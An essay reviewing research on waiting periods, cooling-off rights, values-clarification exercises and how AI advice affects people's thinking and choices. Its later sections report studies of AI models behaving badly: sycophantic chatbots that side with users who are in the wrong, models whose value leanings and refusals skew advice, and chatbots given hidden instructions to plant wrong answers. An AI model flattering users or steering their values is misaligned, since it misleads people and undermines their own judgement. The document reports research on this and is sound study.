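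In *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), the research organisation RAND rated the evidence that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides and total homicides as moderate. Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, reports that RAND's latest review of gun-law studies gives the same rating but finds only limited evidence that waiting periods reduce total suicides.

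Nobody can tell from death rates how a delay prevented a death. Luca and colleagues suggest that a violent mood or the opportunity to use the gun may pass, or that the delay may deter people who want a gun only for a short-lived, malicious purpose. A man who is furious with his neighbour on Monday may have calmed down by Friday, or the neighbour may have gone away. None of these explanations requires the buyer to think harder about whether he wants a gun.

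A wait could harm someone who needs a gun for protection. Giffords, an organisation that campaigns for stricter gun laws, cites a study of nearly one million first-time buyers in California in its *Waiting periods policy summary*. The study found no homicides among the buyers or the people they lived with during the state's ten-day wait. The wait therefore seems to have led to few if any deaths in this group, though a count of homicides leaves out non-fatal attacks and the fear of being unarmed.

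### The right to cancel

A waiting period comes before a purchase is final, whereas a cooling-off right lets the buyer cancel afterwards. European Union law, for example, lets consumers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason.

A buyer who loses interest and does nothing ends up without the product under a waiting period, but keeps it under a cooling-off right. If people come to like things more after choosing them, a buyer may also grow fonder, during the cooling-off period, of a purchase she would not have made if she had waited a week.

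This makes it hard to judge a cooling-off right by how many people use it. If few buyers cancel, most buyers may be happy with what they bought, or they may have forgotten the deadline or found the form too much trouble. If many cancel, some of them may have planned to all along, like people who order three pairs of shoes to try on and send two back.

Suppose Ruth accepts the job on Tuesday night and the firm lets her withdraw until Friday. She has as many days to think as before, but now she will move unless she withdraws.

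### Utah's 72-hour wait

In 2012 Utah became the first American state to put into effect a 72-hour wait between an in-person information visit and an abortion. For *Utah's 72‐Hour Waiting Period for Abortion*, Roberts, Turok and Belusa (2016) recruited 500 women at their information visits and reached 309 by phone three weeks later. By then, 267 of the 309 (86 per cent) had had an abortion and 25 (8 per cent) no longer wanted one. Most of the others had miscarried, had discovered that they weren't pregnant or were still seeking an abortion.

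Fewer than 8 per cent seem to have changed their minds after the visit. The researchers looked more closely at 27 women: the 25 who no longer wanted an abortion, one who was still deciding and one whom the waiting period had pushed past the clinic's time limit. At the information visit, 11 of the 27 had said they would rather have the baby. Another nine had preferred an abortion but felt conflicted, and seven had preferred one with little conflict. So at most 16 of the 309 women, about 5 per cent, went from preferring an abortion to no longer wanting one.

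The study can't show how many of them would have done so without the law, because every woman had to wait. Roberts and colleagues cite earlier research in places with a wait of two hours or none, where 2 to 7 per cent of women who came for an abortion didn't have one, some because they had miscarried or come too late. George Washington University's *New in Women's Health Issues* describes a more direct comparison of Utah clinic records from before and after the law changed. After their counselling session, 80 per cent of women returned for an abortion when the wait was 24 hours, and 77 per cent did when it was 72 hours. The three-point difference could include women who reconsidered, women who couldn't manage the longer wait, and ordinary variation from year to year.

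The women's reasons show how hard it is to separate reflection from deterrence. Of the 34 who were still pregnant three weeks later, 24 said they had changed their minds and 16 mentioned the cost of the procedure, so at least six gave both reasons. One woman's preference changed mainly because of the delay itself. She said that by the time she had found the money, childcare and transport, she was 13 weeks pregnant and no longer comfortable with having an abortion.

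How conflicted a woman felt at the start better predicted what she would do. The average conflict score was 15 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each extra point raised the odds that a woman would still be pregnant at the follow-up by 6 per cent. A woman who scored 20 points higher than another therefore had about three times the odds (1.06²⁰ ≈ 3.2).

According to Bustle's *Abortion restrictions that try to change a woman's mind don't work*, 63 per cent of women reported no change in how sure they felt after the information visit, and 74 per cent reported none after the waiting period.

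Steve Eliason, the state representative who sponsored the law, was not persuaded by such findings. "Nobody ever thought that everybody would change their mind," he said in KQED's *Mandatory waiting period stopped few abortions*. A law can be worthwhile even if it helps only a few people, but its burden on everyone else also matters. Roberts and colleagues point out that clinics already commonly encourage women who feel conflicted to take more time. This can give unsure women the benefit of waiting without a law that makes everyone else wait.

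### Exercises for working out what matters

Ruth could also use the time until Friday more deliberately. Patient decision aids often help people weigh the facts about their treatments, a process researchers call values clarification. The simplest methods describe each option vividly or encourage patients to think about what matters to them. Others give patients a task, such as filling in a worksheet.

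*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) lists many such exercises. A patient might rank her concerns by importance or divide a budget of points among them. She might say how many years of life in full health she would give up to avoid living with a particular condition. Or she might read about several people facing the same decision and pick the one who seems most like her.

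One type of exercise, multicriteria decision analysis, uses a patient's ratings to calculate how well each option fits them. Ruth could do the same with her two jobs. She divides 100 points among the things that matter to her, then scores each job from 0 to 10 on each of them:

| What matters | Weight | New job | Present job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 20 | 9 | 5 |
| Interesting work | 30 | 8 | 3 |
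| Being near her father | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| Colleagues | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.65 | 6.25 |

To get the last row, she multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results and divides by 100. Her present job comes out slightly ahead. But if she moves ten points from being near her father to interesting work, the new job comes out ahead, 6.25 to 5.65. She can now see that her decision depends heavily on how much she values interesting work relative to being near her father, which three evenings of worry might not have made clear.

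Witteman and colleagues combined trials of 43 exercises, comparing people who did an exercise with people who did none or only received the simpler kind of encouragement. The exercises reduced the share of people whose choice didn't fit their values by 4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 6), or about one person in 25. They also reduced people's feelings of conflict about the decision by 0.20 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person who did an exercise would feel less conflicted than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 56 per cent of the time.

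The review excluded trials that tested the exercises only as part of a complete decision aid, so these small effects come from the exercises themselves. Effects this small are easy to miss in a single trial. *Clarifying Values*, an earlier review by Fagerlin, Pignone and colleagues (2013), found mixed results in 13 trials.

Multicriteria decision analysis led to more choices that fitted people's values than other exercises did, but part of this advantage may be circular. The exercise shows a patient which option best fits her ratings. If researchers then judge her choice by similar ratings, she will do well simply by following the calculation.

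An exercise may also help create the values it is meant to reveal. Ruth had probably never thought of her father as worth 35 points out of 100, and on another evening she might have given him 25. A patient might therefore fill in a form, follow it and regret the choice a year later, like the women who explained their taste in posters and then liked the ones they took home less.

Later regret is therefore an important test, and Witteman and colleagues urge researchers to report it. They cite earlier evidence that values clarification can reduce regret, particularly among people who find health information hard to understand. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of patient decision aids* (2021), which covered decision aids and similar help for socially disadvantaged patients, also found better outcomes. But it found no reduction in health inequalities, and most of the studies it reviewed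 followed patients for only a short time.

Deliberative polling applies a similar idea to political opinions. A random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire about an issue, such as energy policy, then reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in small groups and questions experts. At the end, they answer the same questions again. If their answers change, the cause could be the information, the discussion or spending a weekend on a subject they normally ignore. A comparison group that answers both questionnaires without attending can show whether opinions would have changed anyway, but it can't separate these causes.

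A questionnaire on the last afternoon also can't show whether the new opinions will last. The participants go home to the friends, newspapers and habits that shaped their old opinions, and they may forget the arguments that persuaded them. To learn whether a considered opinion is also stable, researchers have to ask again months later. A return to the old view wouldn't prove that the weekend's opinion was a mistake, since people may have forgotten the information that supported it.

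### Who gains from a delay and who pays for it

A delay seems to help people think only if they have something to think about. The online workers who waited without knowing the terms chose no differently from those who didn't wait, and patients did slightly better with an exercise than with encouragement to reflect alone. This suggests that guidance and information help beyond the effect of time. But none of these studies directly compared a worksheet with a night's wait, so they can't show which helps more.

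A waiting period for buying a gun can save a life if it outlasts the buyer's crisis, even if the buyer doesn't use the time to reflect. A similar delay has mostly drawbacks for someone who is calm and has already made up her mind.

In Utah, women who had an abortion waited eight days on average after the information visit, mainly because they couldn't get an earlier appointment. Only 6 per cent of those who waited longer than the law required said one reason was that they wanted more time to think. The information visit cost women an average of $44 in travel, lost wages and childcare, and 6 per cent had to tell someone about the abortion to arrange the visit. In *Spatial dimensions of telemedicine and abortion access*, a woman who was pregnant after a rape said that each symptom made her relive it. She went to Nevada, where a clinic could see her within 48 hours. Some people do value the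 time, but only one participant in the Swedish interviews in *Perspectives on Abortion Services, the Pre‐Abortion Visit, and Telemedicine Abortion* said she had needed the wait to be sure.

The same delay can also be a heavier burden for people with less money. Roberts and colleagues cite a study that found a two-day wait in Tennessee around 1980 added $24 to the cost of an abortion. That was a 48 per cent increase for women on low incomes and a 14 per cent increase for women on higher incomes.

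Ruth loses nothing by waiting until Friday. If she were out of work and behind with her rent, she might lose sleep while she waited, and the firm might offer the job to someone else. As it is, she could fill in her table on Tuesday night, put it away and fill in a fresh one on Thursday without looking at the first. If the points she gives her father have dropped from 35 to 20, she will know to think about that change on her last evening.

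## Do people think less when an AI answer is at hand?

Filling in a table on Tuesday and a new one on Thursday helps Ruth only if she thinks about the job both times. Once she has a well-argued recommendation, she may see no point in thinking about it. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test whether people think less when an AI can give them an answer. Most use puzzles or quiz questions so that researchers can tell when someone has accepted a wrong answer.

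### Planting wrong answers in a chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people. They used seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer and a correct answer that takes a little thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

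Most participants had a chatbot, GPT-4o, next to each puzzle and could choose whether to use it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, always confidently and with a short explanation. The puzzles that got wrong answers were picked at random, so the two kinds of puzzle should otherwise have been equally hard.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71.0 per cent when its answers were correct and 31.5 per cent when its answers were wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they gave that answer 79.8 per cent of the time. Across all three experiments the figure was 73.2 per cent, which may be why press reports give different figures.

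Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no checking. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but still directs the reasoning, such as by using a calculator to work out a bill. Ruth is offloading if she asks an assistant for average rents in the new city, but surrendering if she asks whether to take the job and accepts it because the assistant says she should.

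The 79.8 per cent figure overstates how often the chatbot caused errors, because many people give the same wrong answers without it. People consulted it on 52.8 per cent of the puzzles with planted mistakes, so they adopted the mistake on about 42 per cent of those puzzles (0.528 × 0.798 = 0.42). Yet their accuracy was only 14 percentage points lower than that of people without a chatbot, so on balance only about a third of the adopted mistakes replaced a correct answer. Shaw and Nave also count every adopted mistake as surrender, even if the person read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

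The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for those who didn't, even though about half its answers were wrong. People who got more wrong answers were not clearly less confident. This matters because people decide whether to keep thinking partly by how unsure they feel.

### Rewards, feedback and a time limit

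In another experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for people without rewards or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything it said.

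Shaw and Nave also combined all three experiments to see how often people overruled a wrong chatbot answer and then solved the puzzle. Rewards and feedback raised this share by about 19 percentage points, to 37.1 per cent, but people still adopted the chatbot's mistake 57.9 per cent of the time. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Ruth has much more than 20 cents at stake, but she won't get immediate feedback on her decision.

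A 30-second limit on each puzzle had the opposite effect. It reduced the share of wrong chatbot answers that people overruled and corrected to 6.2 per cent, a drop of about 12 points. The limit seems mainly to have made it harder for people to find a better answer, or to enter one in time, rather than making them trust the AI more. In the experiment that introduced the limit, people followed wrong advice about as often with it (72.3 per cent) as without it (74.6 per cent). When they had no chatbot, they solved a puzzle 32.6 per cent of the time with the limit and 46.9 per cent without it. The limit shortened people's thinking time, not the wait for the chatbot's reply, so these results don't establish whether a slower assistant would help.

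### Fewer people say "I don't know"

An undecided person must judge whether she knows enough to decide. If Ruth says that she doesn't know yet, she has a reason to look up rents and talk to her father. She may do neither if an AI reply that arrives in four seconds makes her feel that she does know.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this judgement in five experiments with 3,132 people. The experiments used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian cartoon *Momo*. Everyone could decline to answer, and some people could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time. In the last experiment, its answer appeared automatically.

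In three of the experiments, some people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows how often people declined:

| Experiment | No money at stake, without AI / with AI | Money at stake, without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI answers on request | 36% / 6% | not tested |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% / 3% | not tested |
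| 2: people also rated their confidence | 17% / 1% | 21% / 2% |
| 3: reminder of the stakes at each question | 32% / 2% | 41% / 8% |
| 4: AI answer shown to everyone | 35% / 1% | 39% / 7% |

Without money at stake, people with AI got 9.2 per cent of the questions right, compared with 27.5 per cent for people without it. Yet the people with AI were more confident, averaging 75.9 out of 100 against 29.6. With money at stake, AI roughly doubled average confidence, from 37.7 to 73.5.

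This overconfidence cost participants money. Under the payment scheme, answering was worthwhile only if a person was more than 50 per cent likely to be right. In the second experiment, people without AI got about 33 per cent of questions right, declined 21 per cent and got 46 per cent wrong, for an average loss of about 8 cents over six questions. People with AI got 17 per cent right, declined 2 per cent and got 81 per cent wrong, for an average loss of about 38 cents. On average, both groups would have done better by declining every question.

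Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions the AI would get wrong because following good advice is usually sensible. If the AI's answers had been correct, people might have said "I don't know" less often simply because they had learned something. The researchers argue that because the answers were wrong, sensible reliance on a dependable tool can't explain the drop.

That argument is too strong, because the participants didn't know the answers were wrong. Someone whose assistant is usually right might reasonably expect it to know the colour of a cartoon turtle. The researchers also tried three leading models, which often answered most of the questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest. Nobody has tested whether "I don't know" becomes as rare when the advice is mostly right. But even reasonable trust in AI can do harm. People with AI gave fewer correct answers in total, so some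 must have accepted a wrong answer when they knew the correct one or could have worked it out.

Film questions also differ from Ruth's because they already have correct answers. Someone who doesn't know the turtle's colour could learn it from a reliable source. But if Ruth says "I don't know" because she hasn't yet formed a preference between the jobs, she still has to decide what matters to her, and no source can decide that for her.

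### After the help stops

People who get used to quick answers may also put less effort into problems they face alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this with 1,222 people. Some could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of fraction or reading problems, while the others worked alone. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three new problems. People could skip a problem without penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

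The table shows the results for these last three problems, where *d* is again the size of the difference in standard deviations.

| Task | People analysed | Solved, after AI / no AI | *d* | Skipped, after AI / no AI | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% / 73% | 0.42 | 20% / 11% | 0.25 |
| Fractions with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 0.19 | 10% / 7% | 0.10 |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 0.42 | 8% / 1% | 0.42 |

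The first fractions experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but anyone with an assistant could solve that many by copying its answers. They excluded 41 of the 163 people who worked alone and 6 of the 191 who had AI, so more people who were weak at fractions remained in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this with a short test before the assistant appeared. It also gave people without AI a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared at the same point as the assistant, in case losing something from the screen disrupted people. The gap in problems solved shrank from 16 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

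People who had worked alone had also practised more, which could explain why they solved more problems later. How often people skipped is better evidence about persistence, but those results are mixed. There was a clear difference in reading but not in the better fractions experiment. All these tests came within minutes, so they can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

In the second fractions experiment, 61 per cent of those who had the assistant said they mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as the 77 per cent for people who had no assistant. The way people used the assistant may not explain this difference, because they chose how to use it. Those who had it but never used it solved 89 per cent. They had worked without AI, just like the people who had no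 assistant, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with, although scores on the test beforehand did not clearly differ.

Liu and colleagues suggest that quick help changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder. They also think that people who rarely struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern among students, with generative AI reducing both the time they spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained. Calculators and spreadsheets did not reduce what students learned, perhaps because they still had to work out how to solve the problem.

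The risk for Ruth, who isn't practising for an exam and may never face this decision again, is that ringing letting agents and having an awkward talk with her father will seem like too much trouble after she gets an answer in four seconds. Experiments with fractions can't show whether that will happen.

### When the assistant agrees

An AI assistant's effect on further thought may depend on whether it agrees with the person. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed decisions by 283 people who read about university students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. After each prediction, they saw an AI suggestion, usually with an explanation, and decided again. When the AI agreed with their first prediction, the second decision took 54 per cent as long as when it disagreed.

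As a test, the researchers had also hidden an instruction in one of the explanations, telling people to pick the option that was plainly wrong. Of the people shown that explanation, 87 per cent missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with all of them, so they may have seen no reason to read further. But the instruction was well hidden, and nobody was shown it after the AI had disagreed with them, so the result doesn't show how much the agreement contributed.

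People may also decide faster when they agree with the AI because they tend to agree with it on easy cases. Spillner and colleagues partly allowed for this in their analysis. A later experiment, reported in *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), avoided the problem by choosing at random whether the AI agreed. In it, 81 people read eight descriptions of symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses for each. A recorded voice, presented as an AI, then confirmed or contradicted each choice, and people chose again. They took 1.82 times as long after a contradiction, or about 4.7 seconds instead of 2.6. Decisions after agreement therefore took 55 per cent as long as those after a contradiction, almost the same proportion as in the study of students.

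Agreement also raised people's confidence in their diagnosis, from 4.46 to 5.42 on a seven-point scale. Contradiction hardly changed average confidence (4.42 to 4.34), partly because it affected people in opposite ways. Those who kept their diagnosis became 0.36 points less confident, while those who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

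Röthlingshöfer and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. Some increase in confidence is reasonable, because agreement from an independent adviser is evidence that one is right. In this experiment, though, the voice agreed or disagreed at random, regardless of the symptoms, so its agreement was not evidence that participants were right, but they had no way to know that. Most participants were young, many came from the researchers' own circles, and the symptoms were not their own.

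In both experiments, people changed their minds in fewer than half of their disagreements with the AI (42.9 per cent of those over students and 45.7 per cent of those over symptoms). In the study of students, they rejected the AI's suggestion about half the time when it was right and they were wrong. Even so, their accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent without the AI to 72.3 per cent with it.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports the weakest influence. In its experiment, 377 people estimated from photographs the probability that someone was over 21, saw the AI's verdict and could then revise their estimate. On average, they moved 7 percentage points towards the AI. They hardly moved when the AI confirmed a firm view, and moved furthest when it contradicted one.

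These people had all committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. That may protect people's own judgement, and Spillner and colleagues found that those who took longer over their first prediction were less likely to change it. But the tasks also differed from the chatbot puzzles. Most people have years of practice at guessing ages, and a verdict of "more likely over 21" contains no argument that could persuade them.

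The assistant's four-second reply could shorten Ruth's thinking or prolong it. If she was already leaning towards the new job, a recommendation to accept may leave her surer and less inclined to reconsider, but it might keep her up thinking for another hour if she was leaning towards staying. She should also be careful about treating agreement as a second opinion, because if she described the new job warmly and her present one as dull, the recommendation may partly reflect her own leaning.

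### Is it reasonable to rely on a good adviser?

People rely on doctors, maps and knowledgeable friends without checking all the information they get. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a system with better judgement can be the best policy. Their data support this more strongly than the name "surrender" suggests.

Suppose an assistant is right a fraction *q* of the time. Using the results of the first experiment, people who have it should solve

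71.0*q* + 31.5(1 − *q*)

per cent of the puzzles. This exceeds the 45.8 per cent that people solve alone whenever *q* is above 0.36. So people did better with the chatbot even though it was wrong about half the time. If it had been right nine times out of ten, they would have solved about 67 per cent. The same calculation for the experiment with rewards and feedback gives:

| Group | Solved alone | With correct AI | With wrong AI | AI helps if it is right more than |
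|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% of the time |
| No rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% of the time |
| Rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% of the time |

The calculation assumes that people would treat a more reliable chatbot the same way. In practice they would probably consult it more and check it less, so its remaining mistakes would do more harm. Still, the chatbot made these mistakes because the researchers told it to. A person is not foolish to follow an assistant that gets 95 per cent of such puzzles right, even if she sometimes adopts a wrong answer she could have caught.

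This defence depends on evidence that the adviser is good at the task. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that an AI tool's authority should be provisional, depend on the context and rest on demonstrated performance. Showing step-by-step reasoning is not enough, because the steps may not reflect how the system reached its answer. By this standard, Ruth could reasonably accept an assistant's answers about notice periods or income tax if it has a good record on such questions.

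A good record is much harder to define for advice about whether Ruth should leave her father. Such choices have no answer that is correct for everyone, so nobody can check how often an assistant has been right about them. An assistant that never makes a mistake about tax could still give Ruth's career more weight than she does.

### From puzzles to a job offer

Nearly all these experiments used tasks with right answers. The diagnosis experiment is a partial exception, because the researchers didn't score any option as correct, but participants still thought they were looking for the right one. We therefore can't use the rates at which people adopted wrong answers to estimate how often people accept bad advice about their own lives, and the accuracy gains don't carry over to such advice either.

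People might decide they have thought enough about a job in the same way they do about a puzzle. An answer to a puzzle and a recommendation about a job can both make someone feel more certain, and agreement can make either question seem settled. Both effects can occur even if the answer is wrong or no correct answer exists, so the findings about confidence and time bear more directly on Ruth's choice than those about accuracy.

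There are also reasons to expect weaker effects on Ruth. Someone doing an online quiz for a small fee has little reason to think hard about a cartoon turtle, whereas Ruth will live with her decision for years. She also knows things about her father and her colleagues that she never typed into the assistant. But if she accepts a reason that doesn't really matter to her, she can't discover the mistake by calculation, as a careful person can with the bat-and-ball puzzle by adding up the two prices.

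The time scale also differs. The participants made their final choices seconds or minutes after seeing the AI's answer, and none of them could come back to the question the next day. Someone who spends less time on the second decision may have finished thinking, or may only have stopped for now. Ruth may close her laptop at night sure that she will take the job, and start to doubt it the next morning.

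## Does AI advice change what people want, and does the change last?

Researchers have to study advice about people's own lives, and follow up later, to learn whether Ruth would still want the new job weeks after an assistant recommended it. Puzzles with right answers can't show this. Many people already take personal matters to AI. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, and one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support.

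### Three weeks after a conversation

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Each person talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the people who had discussed a personal question said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

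This doesn't mean that the chatbot changed three-quarters of these people's plans. In the hobby group, 59.5 per cent also said they had followed its advice, so the difference between the groups was 16 percentage points. The trial compared what people did with what the chatbot advised, not with what they had wanted beforehand. Ruth could truthfully say she had followed the assistant's advice even if she had already decided to accept the job. People also reported their own behaviour, and they may have overstated how much of the advice they followed.

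People did not seem much more cautious when more depended on the advice. The researchers used a program to rate how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming each recommended action was. People reported following high-stakes advice more than 60 per cent of the time, and 62 per cent of those with the most severe problems followed the advice. But most problems were fairly minor, and only seven people fell into the top band for stakes, so the trial is weak evidence about decisions as large as moving to another city. People were somewhat less likely to follow advice about careers (64.8 per cent) than about health (73.0 per cent).

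Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal question felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice felt better than people who didn't, but this was just as true in the hobby group. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives both take more advice and feel better anyway. Well-being is also a rough measure of how good a decision was, since Ruth could be as happy in March as she was before and still wish she had stayed near her father.

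### Handing over the decision

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that people chose to have with a chatbot, rather than ones a researcher asked them to have, as in a trial. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, without reading the conversations themselves.

The researchers looked for three kinds of harm: false beliefs, distorted value judgements and distorted actions. A value judgement is distorted when it no longer reflects what the person herself cares about. An action is distorted when it doesn't fit her values, whether she takes it herself or the assistant takes it for her. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Her value judgement is distorted if Claude leads her to put job titles or pay above the creative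 fulfilment she cares about more. Her action is distorted if Claude drafts a cover letter that leaves out her real motives and she sends it unchanged.

The researchers could not determine people's true values from transcripts, so they measured the potential for distortion instead. They rated the potential for distorted value judgements as severe if a user systematically left moral judgements to Claude, and the potential for distorted actions as severe if a user left many decisions in different parts of life to Claude. Severe potential for distorted value judgements appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and severe potential for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about education and career, though the latter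 category probably includes a lot of coursework.

These rates are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, from "none" to "severe". More fundamentally, a severe case involves someone far more dependent than Ruth. A single question about a job would probably count as mild, and mild cases of each kind appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. So the low rate of severe cases doesn't show how often a quick reply settles an ordinary choice too soon.

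In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that a user had actually made a distorted value judgement or acted against their values. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, and then told Claude "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The lower ratings are partly a result of the method, because the researchers counted expressions of regret among these signs.

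In the main sample, they found such signs of distorted action in about 1 in 5,600 conversations. The true rate is probably higher, because someone who regrets a decision a year later has little reason to return to the chat and say so. They found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgement, but these would be the hardest to detect. If an assistant's reply led Ruth to care more about pay, she might be content with her choice and so never complain about it.

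### The values behind the advice

An assistant can only displace a person's values if its advice favors some options regardless of what that person values. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this with charitable giving in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They asked five leading models which recipient they preferred in every possible pair from a list of 72. In separate queries, a simulated user asked which of the two to give money to.

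The two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation between 0.94 and 0.98 for each model, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91. The models also more often refused to give advice when they had ranked the recipients low, so their refusals were not neutral either.

However, the simulated user never said what she cared about, and she told the model that she knew the decision was subjective. A human adviser who knew nothing about a client's values might also fall back on his own. The experiment shows which way these models lean when they don't know a user's values, but not whether they would override a user who had explained what mattered to her.

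Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, used problems closer to Ruth's. They took 5,728 dilemmas from a collection of Reddit posts that other researchers had put together. The dilemmas came from four advice forums, and each had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped the results under four headings: growth, achievement, security and connection. Three models then had to pick an option in each dilemma. To compare two values *i* and *j*, the researchers calculated

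*R*ᵢⱼ = (times the model chose *i* over *j*) / (dilemmas in which *i* and *j* conflicted)

and then averaged each value's results against the other three. If a model faced 100 dilemmas between growth and connection and chose growth in 60, growth would score 0.6 against connection.

In all three models, connection had the lowest average score and growth scored significantly higher. If this pattern holds for Ruth's dilemma, an assistant would tend to favour the job where she would manage a team over living ten minutes from her father.

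The researchers did not compare the models' choices with people's, so they can't show that the models favour connection less than a human adviser would. Someone who writes to a friendship forum may well be describing a friend who treats her badly, and the option labelled "connection" may be to put up with it. The models also had to choose without asking questions or explaining their choices. Still, their choices varied with the setting, and all three favoured security more often in a forum for women's questions than in the careers forum.

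### Would people's choices become more alike?

People have always taken advice from others who have their own values. Across many people, the advisers' leanings partly cancel out, since Ruth's old teacher might urge her to go while another person's aunt urges him to stay. If everyone consults a few models that lean the same way, the leanings don't cancel out.

Suppose that 1,000 people get offers like Ruth's and that half of them would accept without advice. Now suppose that 400 of them, who are otherwise like the rest, do whatever an assistant recommends, and that it tells them all to accept. Half of the other 600 also accept, so 700 people accept in total. The chance that two people picked at random make the same choice rises from 50 to 58 per cent (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). Each of the 400 has received reasonable advice, but none of them can see the overall effect.

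Chen and colleagues call this risk "value homogenisation", but measured only the models' choices and left the effect on users to later research. Slama and colleagues didn't measure users' choices either. The effect could be smaller than in the example if people tell the assistant what they care about and it adapts its advice.

### Advice that takes the user's side

An assistant can also adapt too much to its users. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than the facts warrant. A perfectly sycophantic assistant would back whatever each person already leaned towards, so it would not make people's choices more alike. But it might make them surer of a first preference they would otherwise have questioned.

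*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In one test, on Reddit posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On seven-point scales, those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right than the other group did, and about half a point lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the chatbot more and rated its replies higher. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict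 and read a single reply. The effects were larger in those experiments, and about the same whether people thought the reply came from a person or an AI.

One possible reason is that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier version of the paper. According to Stanford University (2026), the team also found that making a model begin its answer with the words "wait a minute" was enough to make it more critical.

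These experiments compared two kinds of advice, so they can't show how far either one moved people from their original view. In the imagined conflicts, the non-sycophantic reply was that the person was in the wrong, which matched the Reddit readers' judgment. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so.

Another team's results make this more plausible. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared sycophantic AI with a neutral version that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic version did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

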